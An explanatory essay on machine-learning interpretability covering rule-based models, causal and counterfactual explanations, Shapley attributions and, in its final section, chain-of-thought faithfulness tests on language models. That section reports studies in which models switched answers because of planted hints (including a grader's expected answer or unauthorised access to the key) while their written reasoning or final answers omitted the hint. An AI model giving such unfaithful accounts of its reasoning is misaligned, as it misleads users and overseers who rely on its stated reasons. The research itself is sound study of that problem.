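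Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker requirement, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker requirement seems easy to defend because it would at least make organisations try interpretable methods.

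### Images, text and tables

The case for if-then rules is harder to make when the inputs mean nothing by themselves. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark and pixel 9,352 is light, predict pneumonia" looks like a reason, but no doctor could assess it. Rules about single words have a similar problem, because "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

Rudin accepts that short rules over pixels make no sense. For images she recommends a different kind of interpretable model, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures, and these similarity scores determine the answer. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But a neural network still calculates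 the similarity, so the viewer learns that the two heads matched but may not learn whether colour, shape or lighting made them match.

For tables of data, recent comparisons mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports results for the explainable boosting machine, the kind of model Caruana and colleagues used when they returned to the pneumonia patients. Its average AUC on 24 real datasets was 0.9080, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM, an opaque method that combines many small models. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, LightGBM would rank about one more pair correctly.

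However, the explainable boosting machines contained 2,278 separate components on average. A person can inspect any of them but can't keep them all in mind. The paper's own compact models, with around a hundred components, trailed the leading methods by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on average. Even a hundred is far more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle at once. So on these data, models that people can inspect piece by piece perform almost as well as the best alternatives, but making them even fairly short reduces performance slightly.

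*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were again among the best at predicting quantities, as were methods that search for a formula. Methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train, which may be one reason organisations don't use them.

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. TabPFN is a neural network for tables whose workings *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes as opaque. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines beat XGBoost, another popular opaque method, on a collection of datasets, but TabPFN beat both. The researchers used an opaque model to find which pairs of inputs matter in combination, then put those pairs into the readable model. The way they found the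 pairs doesn't make the final model any less readable, so an organisation could use an opaque model during development without using it to decide cases.

### A simple decision that needs 462 rules

Some decisions are easy to describe but very long when written as rules. Suppose a lender asks 11 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least six yeses. That sentence is a complete description. Written as rules that each give grounds for approval, it becomes "if the answers to questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are yes, approve", then the same for questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and so on through every group of six. There are

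11! ÷ (6! × 5!) = 462

such groups, and no shorter set of rules will do. Someone with exactly six yeses needs a rule that requires all six, because a rule that required only five of them would also approve people with five. Anybody with a different six needs a different rule. A decision tree, which asks one question at a time and branches on the answer, needs 924 end points. With 21 questions and a threshold of 11, the number of rules rises to 352,716.

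Counting and adding are hard to express as if-then rules but easy to express as weighted sums. This is why doctors use hundreds of scoring systems in which they add up a few points. Rudin describes a scoring system, learned from data, for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Its five lines include one point for being aged 18 to 24 and minus one for being 40 or over, and the total corresponds to a risk between 11.9 and 95.3 percent.

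Sums, in turn, cannot express some decisions that short rules can. The pensioners' benefit that Steging and colleagues used required claimants to live near the hospital if the patient was an in-patient and far away if the patient was an out-patient. Two short rules express this exactly, but a fixed number of points for distance cannot, because distance counts in favour of some claims and against others. A long rule set may therefore mean that the decision is complicated, or that a simple decision has been written in an unsuitable form.

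### Rules fitted to an opaque model

A lender that uses a neural network can produce rules by fitting them to the network's outputs. A program called Anchors does this for one decision at a time. It looks for a few facts about the applicant for which the network almost always gives the same answer, even when the rest of the file changes. For example, it might report that the network rejects applicants with debts over 12,000 and less than two years in their job.

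The precision of such a rule is the share of cases fitting it for which the network gives the stated answer, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fit it. If people with those debts and that short a time in their job make up 8 percent of applicants, and the network refuses 96 percent of them, the rule has 96 percent precision and 8 percent coverage. Adding conditions usually raises precision and lowers coverage. A rule that repeats an applicant's whole file has perfect precision, but it covers almost nobody else and doesn't explain the decision.

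High precision here means agreement with the network, which may be wrong about who repays. The rule also gives no information about people it doesn't cover. The network might refuse nearly everyone with debts of 11,000 too, so an applicant with that much debt can't conclude from the rule that she is safe. The 96 percent figure depends on which files the program tried, and may not hold for a new group of customers.

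A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate the network on every case. It can match the network in most cases and still fail badly for one group. Suppose a tree agrees with the network for 97 percent of 10,000 applicants, and all 300 disagreements concern the 400 applicants over 70. The tree would then misstate the network's decision for three-quarters of the older applicants. The lender could detect this by comparing the tree's outputs with the network's for each age group.

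A tree that gives the right answer for the wrong reason would be harder to notice. Rudin's example is an imitation of COMPAS built by journalists at ProPublica, who included race among its inputs and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history, an imitation can use race to match a model's predictions even if the model itself doesn't use race. ProPublica's imitation therefore couldn't show what COMPAS used.

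### How people read rules, and what happens when they edit them

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested whether people understand trees better than weighted sums. They trained one neural network to rate wines and another to sort edible from poisonous mushrooms, using six facts about each item. Then they fitted a tree and a weighted sum to each network. They recruited 340 people online and gave them the tree, the weights or a random mixture of the two. Each person did 40 trials of forward simulation, which means predicting the network's decision on a new case. In another 40 trials, they had to alter one fact to change the network's decision. They sometimes saw the explanation on the screen and sometimes had to remember it.

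People who could see the tree predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for people who could see the weights and 50 percent for guessing. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9 percent on both the mushroom and wine tasks. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, reaching 72.3 percent from memory on the wine task. The better format therefore depended on the data and on whether people could see the tree or weights while predicting. The researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the general public would probably do worse.

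People were much less successful at changing the network's answer. On the wine task, those with weights succeeded 43.6 percent of the time and those with trees only 26.8 percent. The explanations matched the network on 90 percent of the cases shown, but people evidently still couldn't tell where its answer would change. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning, changes that went well past the tree's threshold succeeded more often, which suggests the tree had put the threshold in the wrong place. An applicant who used such a tree to decide how much debt to pay off could easily pay off too little.

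If people disagree with the rules, they might want to rewrite them. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, gave this option to some of 43 university students. One group could only read a tree fitted to a neural network. Another could edit the tree by hand, and a third could edit it with suggestions from the program, which converted the edited rules back into a network. The students predicted the system's decisions about incomes, house prices and heart disease, with these results when the rules were in view:

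| Percentage correct | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student predicting the system: income | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| Student predicting the system: house prices | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Student predicting the system: heart disease | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| System predicting the real outcome | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |

The students who edited the rules were much better at predicting the system, but the system now followed their own rules. This is an advantage for someone who has to work with it every day, but it doesn't show that editing would help anyone understand a system that stays as it was. The edited systems were also considerably less accurate. In an earlier round of interviews, one student said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". AI help recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut the average editing time from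 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

The fall in accuracy also depends on the test data. The researchers had deliberately given the students background rules drawn from different cases than those used to train the network. On cases like those behind the background rules, the read-only system was right 49.5 percent of the time, the hand-edited systems 71.4 percent and those edited with help 75.7 percent. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, however. Deleting the dangerous asthma rule would probably have lowered the pneumonia model's score too. An organisation therefore can't tell from a lower score alone whether edits to its rules have damaged the system or corrected it.

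## What makes an explanation of a decision causal?

ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS could not show whether COMPAS itself used race. To find out what a system responds to, someone has to change one thing and see whether the decision changes. Researchers do this with the files that lenders score and with the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

A structural causal model sets out what depends on what. It lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for each variable that the others determine. The invented lender needs two equations:

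score := income ÷ 5 − debt ÷ 5 + years in current job

decision := approve if the score is at least 6, otherwise refuse

The sign := means that the right side of an equation determines the left, but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. If a manager overrides the score and types in 7, the applicant gets her loan, but her income doesn't rise to match. Her income, debt and years in the job come from outside this small model, so it doesn't describe how they might affect one another.

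### When two reasons would each have been enough

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) separates general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about what caused a particular event. The refused applicant is asking about a particular event. Lawyers often answer such questions with the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Her debt passes this test because she would have got the loan if she had owed 5,000 instead of 15,000.

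The but-for test fails when there are two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose a different lender refuses anyone who has debts over 12,000 or has spent less than two years in their job. The same applicant, with debts of 15,000 and one year in her job, meets both conditions for refusal. The lender would still have refused her if only one of these facts had been different, so by the but-for test neither fact caused the refusal, even though the lender considered nothing else.

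Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They apply the but-for test in altered circumstances. If the applicant had been in her job for three years, her debts would have made the difference, so her debts are a cause, and by the same reasoning so is her short time in the job. They restricted which altered circumstances count, because otherwise too many things would be causes. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and a prisoner dies because C shoots him. The 2001 definition wrongly counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death.

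Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. A set of facts caused an outcome if:

- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while holding some other variables at the values they *actually* had;
- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

When we test whether the applicant's debts caused the refusal, we can no longer suppose she had been in her job for three years, because she had been there for only one. The cause is her debts and her short time in the job together, and each is part of that cause.

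That verdict can change with the program's inner workings. Suppose the lender wrote its two grounds as a rule list, so that the program checks debts first and stops if they are too high. It would refuse exactly the same people as before, but only the debt rule would fire for this applicant. If we hold the job rule at its actual state, "did not fire", and remove her debts, she gets the loan. So her debts alone were the cause. In Halpern's example, which has the same structure, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw causes the bottle to break, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

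Sending the lender test files can't reveal this difference, because both programs give the same answer to every file. The more exact answer also may not be the one the applicant should want, because if the lender tells her only about her debts and she pays them off, it will refuse her next time under the job rule.

Halpern admits he knows no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) applies his definition to programs that decide which arguments to accept when some attack others. The method finds an explanation for every accepted argument, whereas the plain but-for test sometimes finds none.

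### Facts that guarantee a decision and facts that could reverse it

An if-then rule states a sufficient condition for a decision, so the decision follows whenever the facts in the rule hold. A counterfactual identifies a fact that was necessary for the decision, at least given the rest of the file, because the decision would have been different without it.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give exact definitions of both. A set of facts is sufficient if every possible file that shares them gets the same decision, and the set must contain nothing superfluous. A contrastive set contains facts that someone could change, leaving all the others alone, to get a different decision, again with nothing superfluous. The two invented lenders give opposite results for the same applicant:

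| | Sets that guarantee refusal | Sets whose change can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Lender that adds up a score | income, debt and years together | income; debt; years (any one) |
| Lender that refuses for debt or a new job | debt; years (either one) | debt and years together |

To reverse a decision, a person has to change at least one fact in every set of facts that guarantees it. Anyone with a full list of those sets can therefore compute which sets of facts she could change to reverse the decision, and vice versa.

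Neither rules nor counterfactuals are always the better explanation. For the lender that adds up a score, each counterfactual is short, but the only exact rule repeats the applicant's whole file, so she learns very little from it. For the other lender, the rules are short and the counterfactual is longer. Both forms can also produce a long list of explanations. If a lender asks 11 yes-or-no questions and requires six yeses, then for an applicant with three, 28 different sets of answers guarantee refusal, and changing any of 56 different sets could reverse it.

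These rules hold for every possible file, whereas rules from Anchors hold for almost all the files the program tries. The guarantee takes computing time, which Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge as a drawback of logic-based methods.

### Finding the nearest approved applicant

A lender with a neural network can't solve for the missing two points by hand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that needs no account of the network's insides. It looks for the file x′ that is closest to the applicant's real file x and gets the desired output y′:

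min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the altered file, and d is the distance between the original and altered files. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes an output that misses the target y′. In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

Which change counts as the smallest then depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a customer's value and the middle value, and adding up the results. The invented applicant could reach a score of 6 through any one of three changes: an income of 40,000, debts of 5,000 or three years in the job.

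Suppose the typical gaps among the lender's customers are 8,000 for income, 5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. The distances are then 10,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 for income, 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 for debt and 2 ÷ 2 = 1 for the job. The job has the smallest distance, so the lender tells her that three years in the job would have been enough. If its customers' debts varied more, with a typical gap of 12,500, the distance for debt would be 0.8 and the lender would tell her about her debts instead, even though her file and the scoring rule would be the same.

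Squaring the changes instead of taking their absolute size gives yet another answer. With income and debt measured in thousands and time in the job in years, the nearest file would have about 370 more in income, 370 less in debt and 1.85 more years in the job. This answer is correct but hard to use, and Wachter and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because it tends to change only one or two inputs.

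The method had worse problems on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a crude distance measure, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search proposed raising one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. The preferred distance measure fixed this. With it, the search found that a black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had both scored 33.5 and been white.

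So a counterfactual can show that a network uses race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the network ignores it, because race may matter in ways that the nearest file doesn't show. In their results, none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race, although the same network scored all the students. This matters for the ethicist Derek Leben's proposal, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, that people should care about explanations as evidence of whether a decision was fair. They would want to see that things under their control could have changed the outcome and that their race or gender could not. A search for the nearest approved file can supply the first kind of evidence. For the second, somebody has to change the race input and run the system again, and even that won't detect a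 postcode acting as a proxy for race.

The applicant's three routes are equally true counterfactuals, and so are endless mixtures of them, such as an income of 35,000 with debts of 10,000. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. If the lender gives only one, it has chosen which true cause she hears about, and it could easily choose the one that embarrasses it least. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) suggests that no single definition will remove this choice. It lists desirable properties for a program that generates counterfactuals, such as always giving at least one answer and never giving an empty one, and proves that some combinations of these properties are impossible. Each possible combination leads to a different type of counterfactual.

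### A better-paid job that doesn't help

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000. She finds a new job that pays 40,000 and applies again. She now has zero years in her current job, so her score is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5 and the lender refuses her again.

The lender told her the truth about its system, since changing only the income in her file does bring the score to 6. But changing jobs changes both her income and her time in the job. Her action was an intervention in the world, where the two depend on each other, and the lender's model had no equation for that dependence.

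*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) studies this gap. In this field, "recourse" means what a person can do to get a better decision. In the paper's example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in the example save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

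In this calculation, the salary explains $22,500 of the balance, so the remaining $2,500 must come from something particular to this person. When the salary changes to $85,000, the new balance is 30 percent of that salary plus the same $2,500. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest set of *actions* that would change the decision once all their effects are worked out this way, instead of the nearest file. They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the intended file only if nothing else depends on the inputs the person changes.

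The invented applicant can use the same calculation to compare her options. If she changes jobs, she needs a salary of 45,000 to get the loan at once, or 40,000 if she waits a year. If she stays in her current job and pays off 5,000 over the next year, she will have debts of 10,000 and two years in the job, which gives 6 − 2 + 2 = 6. She would then qualify with half the repayment in the counterfactual.

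Such advice depends on the accuracy of the causal model behind it. Karimi and colleagues assume that someone knows the model's full equations and that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes an alternative that works with high probability and requires knowing only which variables affect which, not by how much.

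Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They deliberately left out causal models because they thought a lender would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate one and explain it to the public. They also pointed out that people use counterfactuals to check their files for errors. A clerk's typing mistake in the debt field doesn't affect anyone's income, so it is right to change only that input when checking for errors. This seems a good defence of counterfactuals as explanations, but not as advice. For advice, it might be enough for the lender to publish the rule, since the applicant already knows that a new job resets their years in the job to zero.

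### Dividing up the score

Many lenders would send the applicant a ranking of factors instead of a counterfactual. The usual method comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the early 1950s how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. The SHAP program estimates a version for AI systems, in which the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline.

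Take an average applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and three years in the job, whose score is 8 − 2 + 3 = 9. Starting from that file, switch the inputs one by one to the refused applicant's values. Changing income to 30,000 lowers the score from 9 to 7, changing debt to 15,000 lowers it to 6, and changing the time in the job to one year lowers it to 4. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every possible order of switching. As a formula,

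share of input i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the others have the average applicant's. The part with factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Because this lender just adds things up, the order makes no difference, and the shares are −2 for income, −1 for debt and −2 for the job. They add up to −5, the whole gap between 9 and 4.

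Debt has the smallest share, yet lowering the applicant's debt would by itself reverse the decision. If she took the ranking as advice, she would look at her debts last.

The result is stranger if the lender divides up the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Income and the job then get shares of −½ each, and debt gets exactly 0. This is because switching both income and the job lowers the score to 5 even with average debts, while switching debt and only one of them leaves it at 6. In every order, the decision therefore flips when the later of income and the job is switched, and never when debt is.

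That zero is calculated correctly, because with the average debt of 10,000 her score would have been 5 and the lender would still have refused her. The method compared her debt with the average, while the counterfactual compared it with 5,000. But if the lender told her that her debts played no part in the decision, it would mislead her about something she could act on.

### What attribution can't do

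Shapley values appeal to researchers because they are the only shares that satisfy a short list of conditions. The shares must add up to the gap, inputs with identical effects must get equal shares, and an input that never has an effect must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in those two models.

Because the shares must add up to the whole gap in score, they can be identical for networks that respond differently to the same change. Suppose two networks use only debt. Both give a score of 9 to the average debt of 10,000 and 8 to a debt of 15,000, so debt's share is −1 in both. In one network, the score rises steadily as the debt falls. In the other, paying off the first 2,000 lowers the score before it recovers. An applicant can't tell from the share which network refused her, so she can't tell whether paying off 2,000 will help.

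A general theorem extends this point to any method whose shares add up to the whole gap and combine across sums of models. Such shares may be no better than guessing at how a model behaves near a given case, whether it relies on an input it shouldn't, or what a person should change. The theorem assumes that the model comes from a fairly flexible family, such as neural networks. Someone who knows that the invented lender's system is a weighted sum can still work out from a share of −1 for 5,000 of extra debt that each extra 1,000 lowers the score by 0.2 points.

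One response is to drop the condition that the shares add up, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues is too restrictive. The paper keeps only the rule about sums of models, starts with models so simple that the right explanation is clear, and builds attributions for complicated models from those. The theorem no longer applies, but that doesn't prove the new shares are informative. Another response is to test the model directly. A lender that wants to know whether paying off 2,000 would help can lower the debt by 2,000 and run the network again.

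A different line of attack compares Shapley values with the sufficient and contrastive sets described earlier. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand. With one constant set to 1, it is:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −5 |
| no | yes | 3 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

In a case where both inputs are "yes", the output is 1 because the first input is "yes", and the second makes no difference. In this version, v(S) is the average output over all files that share the inputs in S with the case. That average is 0 when S is empty, 1 when S contains only the first input, 2 when it contains only the second, and 1 when it contains both. The first input raises the average by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its share is 0. The second input raises the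 average by 2 if it is added first and leaves it unchanged if it is added second, so its share is 1, and it gets all the credit even though it made no difference to the output.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common this is by checking every possible rule with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. That left 65,534 rules. They call an input irrelevant to a case if it belongs to none of the sufficient sets. In at least one case, an irrelevant input got a larger share than a relevant one in 62 percent of the rules, and the largest share of all in 1.9 percent. But each rule covers 16 cases, and counted by case, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one about 10 percent of the time and ranked first in roughly one case in 600. They also treated every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is rarely true of real applicants,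 and most of these rules look nothing like a lending policy. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs similar failures for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no rules.

Someone defending Shapley values could reply that they measure something else, namely how much your best guess about the output changes when you learn each input. If you knew nothing about the first input in the table, learning the second would change your guess from 0 to 2. This defense is mathematically sound, but it helps the lender less, because the lender knew both inputs when it made the decision, and the applicant wants to know which of them mattered.

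The critics, Marques-Silva and colleagues, blame the choice of v rather than Shapley's formula. They note that political scientists in the 1950s measured voting power with a different v, which depended only on whether a group of voters wins or loses, not on averages. One can similarly give a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. The first input in the table then gets all the credit and the second gets none. The refused applicant's income, debt and time in the job each get a third, because it takes all three to guarantee her refusal. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, a redefinition of SHAP scores avoids all the known bad cases, and changes to existing programs can remove some of the problems with almost no loss of speed.

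Better definitions don't solve every problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are closely correlated, such as total debt and monthly repayments, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally accurate models, and order every pair of inputs. Two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs, so a faithful ranking would have to put debt first for one and repayments first for the other. The researchers have checked the four-line proof by computer. Averaging the ranking over many models partly solves the problem, but it may be the wrong remedy for a refused applicant, because only one of those models refused her. The theorem matters more to a lender that retrains its system every month and wants to tell the public which factors count most.

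Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that an attribution method can't always suggest a change that would help each person and also give similar answers to similar people. Suppose a lender approves small loans under 5,000 and secured loans over 50,000, and refuses everything in between. People who ask for slightly more than 5,000 should ask for less, and people who ask for slightly less than 50,000 should ask for more. Somewhere in the middle, the advice has to either switch abruptly from "less" to "more" or shrink to no advice at all, which doesn't help the applicants there. The result also covers counterfactual explanations, but the abrupt switch seems a minor problem for them, since both pieces of advice are true and applicants can cope with it.

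Scientists also accept descriptions that are false in some respects, as when a physicist ignores friction. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks whether the distortions in these explanations are equally harmless. She concludes that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations both fall short, but suggests remedies. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, had already tried a remedy for attribution by keeping Shapley's conditions but choosing the comparison to suit the person asking. His two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and want to lower their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Watson's method compares them with different people, so it gives them different shares.

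The same idea works for the refused applicant if she is willing to pay off debt but not to change jobs or wait. We can compare her with an approved applicant who has the same income and the same one year in the job, but debts of 5,000. The gap in the score is now −2, and debt accounts for all of it.

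## Does a language model's written reasoning say why it decided?

A lender could also give the applicant's file to a language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and ask it to decide. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which often improves the answers. The reasoning might read: "Income of 30,000 is modest, and debts of 15,000 are half of it. One year in the job is short. Refuse." The applicant can follow this more easily than a list of Shapley values, and the lender doesn't need a second program to produce it.

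The chain also comes before the decision, so it could have produced the decision. Researchers test whether it did by changing the question or the chain and observing the answer.

### From question to chain to answer

When a model writes its answer, it can draw on the question as well as on the chain it has just written. The question can therefore influence the answer through the chain or around it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a chain faithful if there is no route around it:

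question → chain → answer

P(answer | question, chain) = P(answer | chain)

Someone who had read the chain would then learn nothing more about the coming answer by reading the question too.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) adds two conditions. The chain must be sufficient, meaning that a reader could tell the answer from the chain alone. It must also be necessary, meaning that changing the chain would change the answer. The lender's chain is sufficient, since it ends in "Refuse". But it was not necessary if the model, once it had read the applicant's postcode, would have refused whatever it wrote next.

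Even a chain that meets all these conditions can leave out the real reason. Suppose a branch manager has typed into the file, "I'd rather we didn't lend to her." The model reads this, writes a paragraph stressing her debts, and refuses the loan because of that paragraph. The chain fits the diagram because the note influenced the decision only through the chain, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the note. Researchers therefore have to test whether the answer depends on the chain and, separately, whether the chain names what the answer depends on.

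### Adding a hint

The example of the manager's note resembles a standard experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options and instead gave detailed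 arguments for the wrong answers.

Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained specifically to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent.

More recent models seem to do better, though they vary a great deal. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer than DeepSeek-R1, and 498 multiple-choice questions. The five kinds that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and the chains mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The lowest rate was 39.7 percent, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9 percent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate, but the kind of hint mattered:

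| What the hint told the model | Chains that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The branch manager's note most resembles the professor's opinion, which the chains left out nearly half the time.

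These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was more generous. When Young changed only the judging of the chains, replacing a language model with a mixture of keyword matching and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. So it makes little sense to compare models using rates from different studies.

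Young also searched for telltale words, such as "professor", separately in the chains and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5 percent of the chains contained them, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The search was crude, but the gap is large. If a lender sent the applicant only the final answer, she would probably get the less faithful of the two.

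Some of the test's weaknesses are easy to fix. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to wrong answers, on questions the model gets right without help, and leaves the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. A deeper problem is that researchers can look only for influences they planted. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain that mentions the hint may still leave out other important factors, and that its remaining steps may have had no effect on the answer. A model may also acknowledge one kind of hint but not another. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

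*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading AI developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures. Outsiders can supply some of the missing results, and one team has tested 18 frontier models.

### Cutting the chain short and planting errors

Another group of tests changes the chain of reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) stopped chains partway and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one step as after ten, the answer apparently didn't depend on the other nine. They also inserted mistakes into chains to see whether the answers changed.

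In both tests, models relied on their chains much more for some tasks than for others. They relied on them most for two sets of problems that involve logical reasoning, perhaps because they could hardly do these without writing anything down. Surprisingly, how much the models relied on the chain was not strongly related to how much it improved their accuracy. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, larger models tended to ignore their written reasoning more than smaller ones did.

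Deleting a step from the reasoning is a but-for test, so it can miss a cause that had a backup. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that √144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. If we delete that step, the model still answers 12. It may never have used the step, or it may have used the step originally and then used a memorized answer when the step was missing. The edited chain is also text the model would not have written, so the model's response may be due to the unusual text rather than the missing step.

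Planting an error avoids part of this problem, because a wrong answer that follows from the error is good evidence that the model used the chain. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) take a chain that led to a correct answer, alter one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), delete everything after it, and make the model continue. The model may carry the error through to a wrong answer, openly correct it, or reach the right answer without mentioning it.

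Only the wrong answers are clear evidence that the model depended on the chain. We would hope for a careful reasoner to correct errors openly, so a visible correction is a poor reason to doubt the chain. Silent recoveries are more troubling because the right answer must have come from something the model didn't write. But visible corrections and silent recoveries are hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu gave the program that sorted the cases four different sets of instructions, the share of recoveries it classified as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

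Jia and Mu say they test only whether the chain affects the answer. A model could base its answer on the chain even if the chain came from something the model never mentions, such as the manager's note.

### Turning a stated reason into a new case

If the lender's model lists the applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, the lender can test that explanation by changing the debts and running the model again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applies this test to short texts. A model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative and lists "hate" as the most important word. The researchers then blank out "hate" and run the model again. They count the explanation as faithful if the label changes.

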